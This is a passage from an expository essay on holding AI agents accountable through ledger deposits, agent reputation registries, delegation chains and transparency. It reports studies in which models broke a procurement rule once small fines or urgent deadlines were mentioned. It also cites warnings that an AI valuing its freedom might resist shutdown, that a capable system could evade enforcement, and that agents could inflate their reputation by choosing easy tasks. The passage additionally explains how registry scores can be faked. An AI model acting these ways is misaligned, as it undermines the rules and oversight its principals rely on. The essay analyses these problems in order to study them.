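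### What a public ledger adds to an escrow

In the simulation, a trusted platform that held the deposit and applied the same payment rule produced exactly the same payouts and uncompensated harm as the ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore defend the ledger on the grounds that no single company holds the money, anyone can challenge a claim, the contract pays even if the operator refuses, and the history of claims survives if the operator goes out of business.

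These are properties of the design, which the simulation didn't test. The comparison with escrow is also somewhat unfair, because it assumes that the operator holds the money. An independent bank, like the one in the landlord's arrangement, could keep the deposit safe and pay out even if the operator objected. The ledger's clearer advantages are open challenges and a lasting history, but a platform could offer much of that by publishing its claims in a log like those for web certificates. The case for the ledger is strongest when the parties are in different countries and have no bank or court that both trust.

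Cost is a weaker objection than the estimate by Bindschaedler and colleagues suggests. They put the fees for an undisputed claim on Base at $278, more than a quarter of the $1,000 cap, but they assumed a very high price for computation on the network. At the prices Hua and colleagues actually paid, the same claim would cost roughly 3 cents.

### Whether a penalty on the provider can change the model

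The model that writes to Bob doesn't own the 1 ETH. A human agent who might lose a deposit has a reason to be careful, but a language model may have no stake in its provider's money.

Economic models of delegation mostly assume that someone can hold the agent to its contract, and that the agent wants whatever the contract gives or takes away. An AI agent earns no wage, although an economist could replace the wage with something else the system seeks, such as computing time. Assuming enforcement is reasonable as long as people can switch an agent off or dismantle it, but the assumption would fail for a system capable enough to evade the institutions meant to punish it. One answer is that people would stop using agents they couldn't hold to a contract, leaving only enforceable ones in use, but they would have to notice the problem in time.

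Most of these models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. A promise about email recipients has the same limitation. The assistant could post a confidential message on a public web page without breaking its promise, because nobody thought to include web pages.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual incentives will work on AI agents. By default they don't value money or freedom, so fines and imprisonment have no obvious effect on them. Developers could perhaps make them care about money, but Kolt warns that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. An assistant that cared about its own funds might put them ahead of its user's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

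Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. Unlike a manager who invents repairs, an AI agent that misstates a company's refund policy usually lacks competence rather than loyalty, so a threat won't teach it the policy.

These doubts are persuasive about penalties aimed at the model. But a deposit is aimed at the provider, which cares about money and can retrain the model, restrict its tools or withdraw it. Kolt himself proposes assigning liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. One test he suggests is whether a party can alter the agent's design or operation. He also cites the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that AI producers care about their reputations and could train their agents to take account of reputational penalties.

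On this view the provider is the agent in the economic sense, and the model is more like a machine the provider has chosen to use. This makes the competence objection much weaker, since a provider that pays for every mistake has a reason not to offer the model for work it can't do. The provider also can't avoid paying by pointing to the model's autonomy. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that ordinary agency law might let operators avoid liability by failing to control their programs, but the contract behind a deposit pays out regardless of how much control the provider had.

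The deposit still has to be large enough to give the provider a financial reason to prevent violations. Suppose an assistant breaks its promise in 50 of 1,000 sessions, and an extra check before each email would reduce that to 10. Half of all violations lead to a successful claim of 0.1 ETH. The provider owes 2.5 ETH without the check and 0.5 ETH with it, so it should be willing to spend up to 2 ETH on the check. But if the deposit is only 1 ETH, the provider can lose no more than that. The check then saves it only 0.5 ETH, and the provider won't add the check if it costs more.

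Many providers also rent their models from other companies. Hua and colleagues tested ClawsBench with OpenClaw, an open-source harness that ran another company's model. A small firm with a similar product can add checks or change suppliers, but it can't retrain the model, and the company that could retrain it has deposited nothing. The firm might demand compensation from its supplier if it is a big enough customer.

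Neither prototype tested whether providers would behave this way, because Hua and colleagues measured violations by models whose developers had no money at stake, and Bindschaedler and colleagues introduced the faults themselves.

### Experiments with fines and punishment

Some researchers have used a public goods game to test whether language models respond to penalties within a task. In this game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone, but does best by letting the others contribute. People usually contribute more when players can punish those who hold back. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a round of punishment did not increase cooperation among AI agents at any model size tested. Some of the agents punished the players who had given most.

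In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could choose to join a group that allowed both rewards and punishments. The best models contributed about as much as people do, but all the models relied mainly on rewards, whereas people mostly punished. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that the models respond to deterrence. In both experiments, players also imposed the penalties on one another, which may work differently from a fine fixed in advance.

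A closer test comes from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), in which twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of printer toner. A state regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. In some versions, the instructions also mentioned a fine on the company and how likely an audit was.

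When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the models complied every time and the other two complied in 96 and 83 per cent of runs. Okamoto and colleagues then added a $2,400 fine with a low chance of an audit. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 100 to 48 per cent for Gemma 4 and from 83 to 62 per cent for GLM 4.7 Flash. Five models still complied every time. The remaining four fell by 4 to 12 percentage points, which could be chance, since each figure comes from at most 25 runs.

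The penalty condition accounts for part of this. Breaking the rule saves $2,400, so a fine of $2,400 deters only if detection is certain. With a fine of $7,200 and a likely audit, Gemini complied every time again. But an agent that weighed only costs would have bought the cheap toner when nobody mentioned a fine, and Gemini never did. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which parents collected their children later after a daycare centre introduced a fine, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. The stealing experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair had a similar result.

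Small fines reduced compliance more when the instructions only reported that the regulation existed, from 93 to 40 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and from 60 to 8 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. But when Grok was told that another company had been fined, its compliance under the same small fine rose from 8 to 92 per cent. Time pressure outweighed nearly every other factor. With a small fine and an urgent deadline, no model complied in more than 9 per cent of runs.

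So some models respond to a penalty on the company they work for, even though they own nothing themselves. They may have learned from human writing how people in business treat fines, and the experiment can't show whether they care about the money beyond that. It included none of Anthropic's models and only one from OpenAI, an open-weight model, and the twelve models tested differed too much to guess how others would behave.

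It seems safest for a provider to give the agent the rule as a command, without mentioning in the instructions what breaking it would cost. Okamoto and colleagues recommend this for models that react as Gemini did. But the cost may be hard to keep from the agent. The payout and the reserve are on a public ledger so that users can check them, and an agent with web access could look them up too.

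## Public registries of AI agents' identity and conduct

A deposit can compensate a user after an AI agent breaks a promise, but someone choosing between agents also wants to know how each has behaved in earlier jobs. ERC-8004, a technical standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, provides public registries for this purpose. They are meant to help agents that have never dealt with each other decide whether to do business. The registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and grew quickly, but most entries are of little use to anyone hiring an agent.

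### Choosing a translator

ERC-8004 has separate registries for an agent's identity, its reputation and the validation of its work. If a firm asks its assistant agent to have a contract translated, the assistant could check these registries when considering a translation agent.

A starts with the Identity Registry, which gives B's number, its owner's account and a link to a registration file that B's owner wrote. The file describes what B does and gives an address where other programs can reach B. Ethereum's draft standard, *ERC-8004*, acknowledges that the registry cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

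The Reputation Registry holds reviews of agents. Each review has a number, up to two labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details such as proof of payment. An agent can ask for another agent's average score, but has to specify which reviewers to include.

To use the Validation Registry, B's owner sends the inputs and outputs of a job to a validator, such as a service that reruns jobs. The validator posts a result from 0 to 100. This could be the best evidence of the three, but B's owner chooses both the jobs and the validator, so A also has to assess the validator. A probably couldn't have used this registry in 2026, since *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no live Validation Registry on the three blockchains it studied up to 13 May.

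| Entry | What kind of statement it is | What A can check |
|---|---|---|
| B's number, owner's account and registration date | Fact | All of it, on the ledger |
| B's description of its services | B's own claim | Only that B's owner linked to it |
| A customer's score of 95 | Opinion | Which account gave it, and when |
| Proof of payment | The reviewer's claim | Whether the payment took place, but not whether the work was good |
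| A validator's result | The validator's finding | Depends on the method; A could repeat a rerun |

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise each customer to review it when it accepted the customer's job. This would have tied reviews to jobs, although the agent could also have authorised accounts that its owner controlled. The version now in use drops this rule and lets anyone review an agent except its registered owner and operators.

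### What the registries contained in 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and review on the Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain blockchains. They treated reviewers as linked if the first money in their accounts came from the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
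| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Linked reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with reviews only from linked reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical network fee for one review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that listed a service. An empty registration is not necessarily dishonest, because some platforms register identities in bulk and pass them on to customers. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of all registrations.

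Other studies report similar results. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examines the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours of the launch. Of these, 2,144 linked to a file, but Liu could retrieve and read only 72 of the files. A single account had written 65.8 per cent of the reviews. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analyses 386,665 identities, more than twice as many as Xiong and colleagues' study. That study covers only three blockchains and ends in mid-May, which may explain the difference. In either case, the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents are working.

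The reviews are weaker still. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of them referred to neither a payment nor a task. Some reviewers might have been real customers who left out the proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of payment that agents there commonly use. Only 6.2 per cent had, though some of the others may have paid in another way. One review on Ethereum, reproduced in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), gives an agent a score of 80 without mentioning any work it did. The comment reads, "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry."

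The scores are also hard to compare. Some scores labeled "review" are ratings out of 5, some are ratings out of 100, and some are an agent's revenue in dollars, so an average of them is meaningless.

### False reviews and retaliation

Agent B's owner can't review B from his registered account, but he can open another account and review B from there. Computer scientists use the term "Sybils" for accounts that one person controls while pretending to be many people.

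The registry's average makes this easy. If B has n reviews with an average of m, one more review can move the average to any target t if its score is:

(n + 1)t − nm

If B has 20 reviews averaging 95, a rival can bring that average down to zero with a single score of −1,900, because the registry sets no useful limits on the numbers people can enter.

Restricting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this attack, but B's owner could still buy a better average. If B has 20 reviews averaging 80, adding 20 reviews of 100 raises the average to 90 and costs about 5 cents in fees on Base. Using the median would make single extreme scores harmless, but the owner could still outnumber 20 honest reviewers for about the same price. Xiong and colleagues found that the typical rated agent needed only one extra review of 100 to reach an average of 90.

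Linked reviewers were identified by a shared source of money. This does not prove fraud, because two strangers may have received their first coins from the same exchange. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores with the same labels. This pattern is more consistent with automated reviewing than with independent customers.

Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a payment or task for each review, and limiting the combined influence of accounts funded by the same source. The first rule would deter only some false reviews, since an agent's owner could pay the agent from a second account and get the money back, less fees. The rule would deter more of them if a marketplace took a commission on each payment.

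Two later proposals rely on relationships between agents. In *AgentValve* (2026), creating more accounts around an agent does not increase the total that honest agents are willing to risk on that group. If the total is 50, a thousand false accounts would share that 50. *Anduin* (2026) also uses connections between agents to make manipulation harder. Relying on connections seems more promising than looking for false reviews one at a time, but an honest newcomer without any would have trouble getting started.

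Honest customers also risk retaliation. If A is a registered agent and gives B a bad review, B can give A a worse one for a few cents at most. Because reviewers can revoke their reviews, B could then offer to revoke its own if A does the same. eBay had a similar problem when buyers and sellers rated each other, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Requiring proof of payment would not prevent this retaliation, because A and B did trade.

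If customers keep quiet to avoid retaliation, bad conduct goes unrecorded. One remedy is to publish both reviews at the same time. On a ledger, A and B could each post a hash of their review and reveal the text later, so that neither could adjust its review to the other's. B could still attack A from a different account, unless the registry also dealt with Sybils.

### Returning under a new name

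A bad record deters B's owner only if he would lose something by abandoning the name. He loses almost nothing if he can register B under a new name and get the same work on the same terms. The medieval judge's list had the same weakness if a merchant could return to the fair under another name.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) argue that when new names are easy to get, a community has to treat newcomers with suspicion, because any newcomer could be a cheat who has just changed names. If newcomers got the same terms as everyone else, a cheat would lose nothing by starting again.

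Suppose an established agent earns 10 on an honest job and can gain an extra 30 by cheating, and customers always find out. If newcomers also earn 10, a cheat can start again under a new name and keep the extra 30. Now suppose newcomers earn only 2 on each of their first four jobs. Starting again then loses the cheat 32, which is 2 more than he gained. But every honest newcomer also gives up 32. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in their model, no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation than making newcomers start on lower earnings.

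They also discuss two ways of avoiding the problem. An entry fee lets customers trust newcomers but, like a deposit, excludes people who can't afford it. Or a trusted body could issue each participant one name that can't be replaced. For AI agents, the name would have to belong to the operator, because one company can run thousands of agents. It is also unclear who would issue the names. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes open environments, where agents interact over public infrastructure with no central governing authority.

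ERC-8004 doesn't solve this problem. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes an agent's identity in the registry from its economic identity, and finds that the standard provides only the first. B's number is permanent, but its owner can stop using it and register another, or sell it together with its reviews. The ledger records the sale unless he makes it by handing over his private key.

False reviews make the problem worse because they let a cheat start again under a new identity without facing the suspicion of newcomers. If customers on Base treat an agent as established once its average review score passes 90, a new agent can reach that score with one false review, which costs 0.27 cents. The cheat's old record is then worth no more than the few cents it takes to replace it. The suspicion falls mainly on honest newcomers who don't buy reviews.

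### A new model under the old name

An owner can also change an agent while keeping its name. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't cover the language model it uses, even though agents can behave very differently with different models. B might earn 200 good reviews with one model, and those reviews would stay attached to B's number after a switch to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes.

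*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity include its operator, the version of its model or software, and the tasks it is allowed to do. The version would still be only the owner's claim unless the model's supplier or special hardware attested to it.

Customers could ignore all reviews from before the change, but every upgrade would then make B a newcomer again, and its owner would have a reason to put off even security fixes. It would be better to keep the record with the operator and mark each review with the version that did the work. A could then decide how much weight to give the older reviews.

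### Authority that grows with the record

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, leaves each delegator to judge whether an agent's record is good enough. It defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that depends on the job. A delegator might accept ten good reviews for an agent translating a brochure but want fifty for one translating a contract, so an agent with an excellent reputation could still fall short for the contract.

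Under this framework, an agent gains authority as it builds a good record. An agent that has earned little trust faces mandatory oversight and limits on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation can work with little intervention.

In the newcomer example, an agent who cheats on his first job and changes his name has to repeat only one badly paid job, so he loses 8. He loses 16 if he cheats on the second job, 24 on the third, and 32 on the fourth or any later job. Customers should therefore give newcomers jobs on which they could gain less than 8 by cheating, and raise this limit gradually to 32. If the limit rises faster than the value of the record, an agent can behave well on a few small jobs and then profit by cheating on a large one.

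Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. They suggest replacing a single reputation score with signed credentials for particular skills. For example, a reputable industry body could certify that an agent can translate legal documents, which would be better evidence of that skill than hundreds of good reviews for translating menus.

They also propose automatically cancelling an agent's permissions, and those of every agent down the chain it has hired, if its reputation suddenly drops. People have more reason to post false reviews when more authority depends on a score. The proposal would be dangerous with ERC-8004's present scores, because a rival could interrupt B's work with one extreme review costing a few cents.

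### Finding who is at fault in a chain

Suppose A hires B to translate the contract, and B hires a third agent, C, to extract the text from the scanned pages. C puts the scans on a public website, where a competitor finds them. The firm wants to know which agent's operator should pay.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent that passes on part of a task should grant only the permissions needed for that part. In this case, there would be three signed permissions:

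1. The firm allows A to share the contract with a translator but forbids publication.
2. A allows B to translate the contract and hire one other agent, and repeats the ban.
3. B allows C to read the scans, and repeats the ban.

If the permissions form a hash chain, a reader can see whether any agent granted more than it had received.

The firm also needs evidence of what happened to the contract. A, B and C should each sign a receipt when they receive the document or scans, much as a service signs a receipt for an agent's request. The website's log should show that C's account uploaded the scans. The firm can then check each agent in order until it finds one that exceeded its permission.

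| What the records show | Who is at fault |
|---|---|
| All three permissions forbid publication | C |
| Only B's permission to C allows publication | B |
| A's permission to B allows publication, and B passes this on | A |
| The firm's own permission allows publication, and A and B pass this on | The firm |

Now suppose nobody has a record of B's permission to C. C's operator says B asked for the scans to be published, and B's operator denies it. Both accounts fit the remaining records, so the firm can't tell whether B or C is at fault, just as Zhao's auditor couldn't tell who sent the fourth email. The firm can still clear A, which passed the ban along.

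A's contract with B could make B's operator pay for any harm done by an agent B hires, unless B can produce a permission that includes the ban and that C has countersigned. B would then have a reason to get C's signature before handing over the scans. This would compensate the firm, but B's operator may have to pay for harm that was C's fault.

If B never signed a receipt for the contract, A may be unable to prove that B received it, and the firm will seek payment from A's operator, further up the chain.

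A may not know that C exists, because B may prefer not to reveal its suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should monitor C and send A a signed report, and that a third party should certify B's monitoring. Once B has signed the report, it can't easily deny having hired C. But B decides what to report, and it has reason to leave out C's mistakes or to blame C for B's own. The website's log is better evidence because none of the three agents wrote it.

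People may also disagree about what a permission meant, even when the records are complete. If C uploaded the scans to a file-sharing site where anyone with the link could read them, someone has to judge whether that was publication. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can spread quickly along a chain of agents if each one carries out any request that doesn't break an explicit rule. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them.

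A review in ERC-8004 has optional fields for the task and the payment, but no standard field for other agents that worked on the job. If A gives agent B a bad review for a job that agent C also worked on, nothing appears on C's record unless someone reviews C as well. B could review C, truthfully or falsely, and the registry would accept either review without evidence.

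## Federal Reserve transcripts and decisions made under observation

Many reviews in the agent registries are worthless because anyone can invent them. But even an accurate record can make an agent's decisions worse. An agent who cares about his reputation may choose what will look good in the record over what he believes would serve the principal. This breaks no rule, so the principal can't penalise him for misconduct.

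In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) distinguishes between a principal seeing what an agent did and seeing how it turned out. Seeing the outcome helps the principal, but seeing the action as well can lead the agent to ignore useful information.

### A fund manager who wants to look able

Suppose an investor hires a fund manager to bet on whether a company's share price will rise or fall, which are equally likely. Half of all managers are able and half are ordinary, and neither the investor nor the manager knows which kind the manager is. An ordinary manager's research is no better than a coin toss. An able manager's research is always right when the price is about to fall, but no better than a coin toss when it is about to rise. These probabilities come from Prat's example.

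The manager's pay does not depend on the bet. He wants the investor to think he is able, because that will bring him future work. Economists call this motive a career concern. The table divides the possibilities into eight equally likely cases.

| What the share does | What the research predicts | Cases with an able manager | Cases with an ordinary manager | Chance that the manager is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
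| Falls | Fall | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Falls | Rise | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rises | Fall | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Rises | Rise | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

A manager who follows his research wins the bet in the first and last rows, which is five cases out of eight.

Suppose first that the investor learns only whether the bet made money, not which company it was on or which way the manager bet. Three of the five winning cases have an able manager, but only one of the three losing cases does, so the manager wants to win. (Prat's manuscript prints 2/5 for the chance that a losing manager is able, but the probabilities give 1/3.) His research is right in two cases out of three when it predicts a rise, and in three out of five when it predicts a fall. He therefore does best by following it, which is also what the investor wants.

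Now suppose the investor sees the bet and the share price, and expects managers to follow their research. The last column then gives her opinion of the manager in each case. A manager whose research predicts a rise has two options:

- He can bet on a rise. There is a one in three chance that the share falls and she concludes that he is certainly ordinary. Otherwise she thinks he has a 1/2 chance of being able. On average, her estimate is 1/3.
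- He can bet on a fall. If the share does fall, her estimate is 2/3, and if it rises, her estimate is 1/2. On average, it is 5/9.

The manager bets that the share will fall, although he will probably lose her money. Able managers are good at spotting falls, so whatever the share does, this bet never makes him look worse than betting on a rise would.

The investor will soon stop believing that bets reflect research. Prat proves that in this example the bet reveals nothing about the research in any equilibrium. Managers all bet the same way because betting differently would not improve the investor's opinion of them. They win half of their bets instead of five-eighths, and the investor can no longer tell which managers are able.

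### When seeing the action does no harm

The result depends on how lopsided the able manager's skill is. If he could also recognise at least three-quarters of the shares that were about to rise, a correct bet on a rise would improve his reputation enough that he would follow his research even with the investor watching. She should then look at the bets, because she would learn more about him without making his bets worse.

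In the original example she should commit not to look, which is difficult because once the manager has placed an honest bet, she can only gain by seeing it. Prat finds that the temptation is greatest where looking does most damage, because managers most want to imitate actions that reveal a lot about ability.

Prat's result is compatible with Holmström's theorem that any informative signal about an agent's action can improve his contract, because the two models make different assumptions. In Holmström's model, the principal can tie pay to what she sees, and the agent is tempted to avoid effort. In Prat's, the principal can only form an opinion of the agent and decide whether to keep him, and the agent finds both actions equally easy and cares only about how able the principal thinks he is.

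Prat also considers outcomes that the principal may never observe. Only the fear of failure keeps a manager from making the fashionable bet, so an investor who is unlikely to learn how bets turned out has more reason to avoid seeing which bets the manager makes. A principal therefore should not reveal a decision before its results are known. Prat notes that more than thirty countries have open-government codes, and all of them allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. In Sweden, citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it.

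A later theoretical paper, *Costly transparency* (2012), goes further and concludes that when everyone already has a firm expectation about the right action, the principal should observe either the action or the outcome, but never both.

Prat notes that pension funds in the United States seem to have performed worse than mutual funds, even though pension fund investors watch managers more closely and ask them to explain their strategies. This fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

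### The transcripts in the archive

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the American central bank, provided a better test by accident. It has nineteen members: seven governors based in Washington and twelve presidents of regional reserve banks. Twelve of the nineteen vote at any one time. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes how the members found out that a record of their discussions existed.

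Since the 1970s, staff had taped the meetings to help write the minutes. Members believed that staff erased the tapes afterward. Staff did record over them but kept typed transcripts in an archive. Most members learned this during a conference call on 15 October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, had told Congress that publishing discussions could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Federal Reserve nevertheless agreed to release the old transcripts once they were five years old, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to new ones.

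Researchers therefore have nearly complete transcripts from before and after members began to expect outsiders to read them. The studies of audited officials could not separate the effect of publication from the effects of the other things that came with it. At the Fed, staff recorded the meetings in both periods, and no new penalty accompanied the change.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to test whether members with career concerns became less willing to disagree. They looked at what members said because much of the disagreement doesn't appear in the votes. Meade (2005) found that voting members voiced disagreement about the interest rate 11.8 per cent of the time between 1989 and 1997, but dissented in only 7.5 per cent of official votes.

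Meade and Stasavage compared 72 meetings from those years and found that members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals less often after 1993. Their earlier working paper, *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (2004), reports an effect on opinions about both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's stated leaning on its next move.

Comparing averages from before and after 1993 cannot show that publication caused the change. The economy was different in the later years, and President Clinton had appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. Members may have had less to disagree about.

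### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing members with one another. A newcomer has more to prove than someone whose ability outsiders already know, so publication should affect newcomers more, but a change in the economy affects everyone at the same meeting. The study follows the 19 people serving in October 1993 for the four years before and after that date, and measures experience by each member's years of work in the Federal Reserve.

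It also separates two parts of each meeting. Members first discuss the state of the economy, usually with prepared remarks. They then discuss what to do about interest rates after Greenspan has stated his view, so they have to respond to him and to each other. Hansen and colleagues expected extra preparation to show up mainly in the first discussion and conformity in the second. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a program that groups words into topics to measure what each member talked about.

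The table shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before publication.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Share of time spent on data | +24% | no clear difference |
| Separate statements | no clear difference | −34% |
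| Questions | no clear difference | −52% |
| Predicted chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy and a narrower range when discussing interest rates. They seem to have prepared more, then read out their conclusions and avoided the debate that followed.

One check weakens the evidence for preparation. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy appeared to rise by 47.5 per cent, almost the same as after the real change. The 1990 estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the other measures of preparation did not show the same pattern, but such a large estimate for a date when nothing changed is still a concern.

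The fall in open disagreement is also less certain than the fall in participation. The figure in the table's last row is about 3 percentage points and is a prediction based on the topics a member discussed. When Hansen and colleagues applied their method to the disagreements Meade and Stasavage identified, newcomers disagreed less after 1993, but the difference was not statistically significant. The drop in questions and statements is much larger. Staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short remarks, but that would explain the difference only if they cut more from newcomers than from veterans.

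To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how often a member's colleagues took up his topics later in the meeting or at the next one, reasoning that they would do so if he had something useful to say. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation helped at least as much as conformity hurt, though they say this does not prove that monetary policy improved.

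Even the narrower conclusion needs some caution, because the measure can't easily distinguish informing Greenspan from anticipating him. A newcomer who guessed what he was going to talk about next, and talked about it first, would also score well for influence.

In the working paper *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tested more directly whether members gave the right advice. They fitted a model of the committee to data from 1970 to 2008 and estimated how often each member recommended the appropriate policy. Publication improved recommendations in recessions and worsened them in booms. If errors in either direction are equally harmful, recommendations improved overall. The improvement came mostly from members who hid their usual preference for high or low rates to look competent and unbiased.

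In this model, publication made governors more conformist and regional presidents less conformist. Some members, especially presidents, went against what outsiders expected. Other theories of career concerns predict this for people who know their own ability, because an unexpected choice can signal confidence. The manager in Prat's model does not know his own ability, so he has no such reason to stand out. The estimates of good advice depend on the model's assumptions, but they agree in direction with the influence measure. Together the studies suggest that publication did some good on balance, though it made parts of the discussion worse.

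A published transcript also gives members a reason to do their real arguing elsewhere. According to a former governor quoted by Hansen and colleagues, Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. These visits probably don't explain the main results, which became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left the governors out. But a complete transcript of a meeting can still omit part of how the committee reached its decision. Chilean officials similarly moved their purchases away from the procedures that auditors checked most closely.

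### Surgeons who could choose their patients

Prat's manager has to make a bet every time. But an agent who can turn down work can also look able by accepting only easy cases, even when the record contains only outcomes.

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, naming both hospitals and surgeons. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined the effect on older patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme. A surgeon can decline to operate on someone who looks likely to die, but a hospital has little control over who has a heart attack nearby. The study therefore compared surgery patients with heart attack patients in general, and both groups with those in states that did not publish death rates.

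After the reports came out, patients going into bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those in other states, but heart attack patients as a whole did not. Surgeons appeared to be avoiding the sickest people. The reports also improved the matching of patients to hospitals, but on balance spending rose and health got worse, especially among sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports did harm, at least in the short run.

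Peterson and colleagues (1998) had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery among New York's Medicare patients fell by 33 per cent between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 per cent nationwide, and that the number of New Yorkers leaving the state for surgery had not risen. But the death rate after surgery can fall just because surgeons operate on healthier people. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by including patients who never had an operation.

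Their own study has weaknesses too. Only two states published death rates, so any other change in heart care there at the time could have affected the results. They also inferred how ill patients were from earlier hospital use, which misses much of what a surgeon sees at the bedside. And the study covered too short a period to show whether hospitals with bad results later improved. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) found that New York hospitals with unusually high death rates lost patients after publication and then reduced those rates.

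Later evidence from a different procedure supports the concern about avoidance. Joynt and colleagues (2012) studied Medicare patients who had heart attacks in 2010. In the three states that published death rates for a procedure to open blocked arteries, 37.7 per cent of these patients had it, compared with 42.7 per cent in a group of states that did not publish them. Overall death rates were not clearly different, so doctors may have been avoiding some procedures that would have done little good, as well as some that patients needed.

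### Adjusting for difficulty

Both states already adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were. The usual method estimates each patient's risk from recorded characteristics, adds up the risks to get an expected number of deaths, and compares this with the actual number. This protects surgeons who take difficult cases only if the formula includes every sign of risk that the surgeons can see.

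Suppose the formula predicts death rates of 1 per cent for low-risk patients and 10 per cent for high-risk patients. Half of the high-risk patients are frail, which a surgeon notices but the formula leaves out. Of the frail patients, 15 per cent die, compared with 5 per cent of the other high-risk patients.

| Patients accepted | Expected deaths | Average actual deaths | Actual as a share of expected |
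|---|---|---|---|
| 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk, half of them frail | 2.8 | 2.8 | 100% |
| 80 low-risk and 10 high-risk, none of them frail | 1.8 | 1.3 | 72% |

The surgeon appears to cut deaths by more than a quarter by refusing ten frail patients, without operating any better. Tomašev and colleagues warn about agents that accept only easy tasks. Their warning applies even when the record adjusts for difficulty, if the agent judges difficulty better than the formula does.

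Adding frailty to the formula would help, but if the surgeon records it, he can exaggerate how ill his patients are, which would raise his expected number of deaths. An independent doctor could make the assessment before the surgeon decides whether to operate.

Another option is to publish results for everyone who arrives with the condition, including people who never have surgery. Refusing a patient would no longer remove him from the hospital's figures. This follows from Dranove and colleagues' comparison, but it suits hospitals better than individual surgeons, who do not control the rest of a patient's care.

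### What to record and when to publish it

The case for recording outcomes rather than actions is strongest when a task calls for judgement and the agent can't choose his cases, and much weaker when the aim is to detect dishonesty. The landlord could not tell from a working pipe whether anyone had repaired it, and an unauthorised payment is a breach even if it turns out well. If the principal can state in advance which actions are forbidden, the agent doesn't need to guess what an able person would do, so recording his actions carries less of the risk Prat describes.

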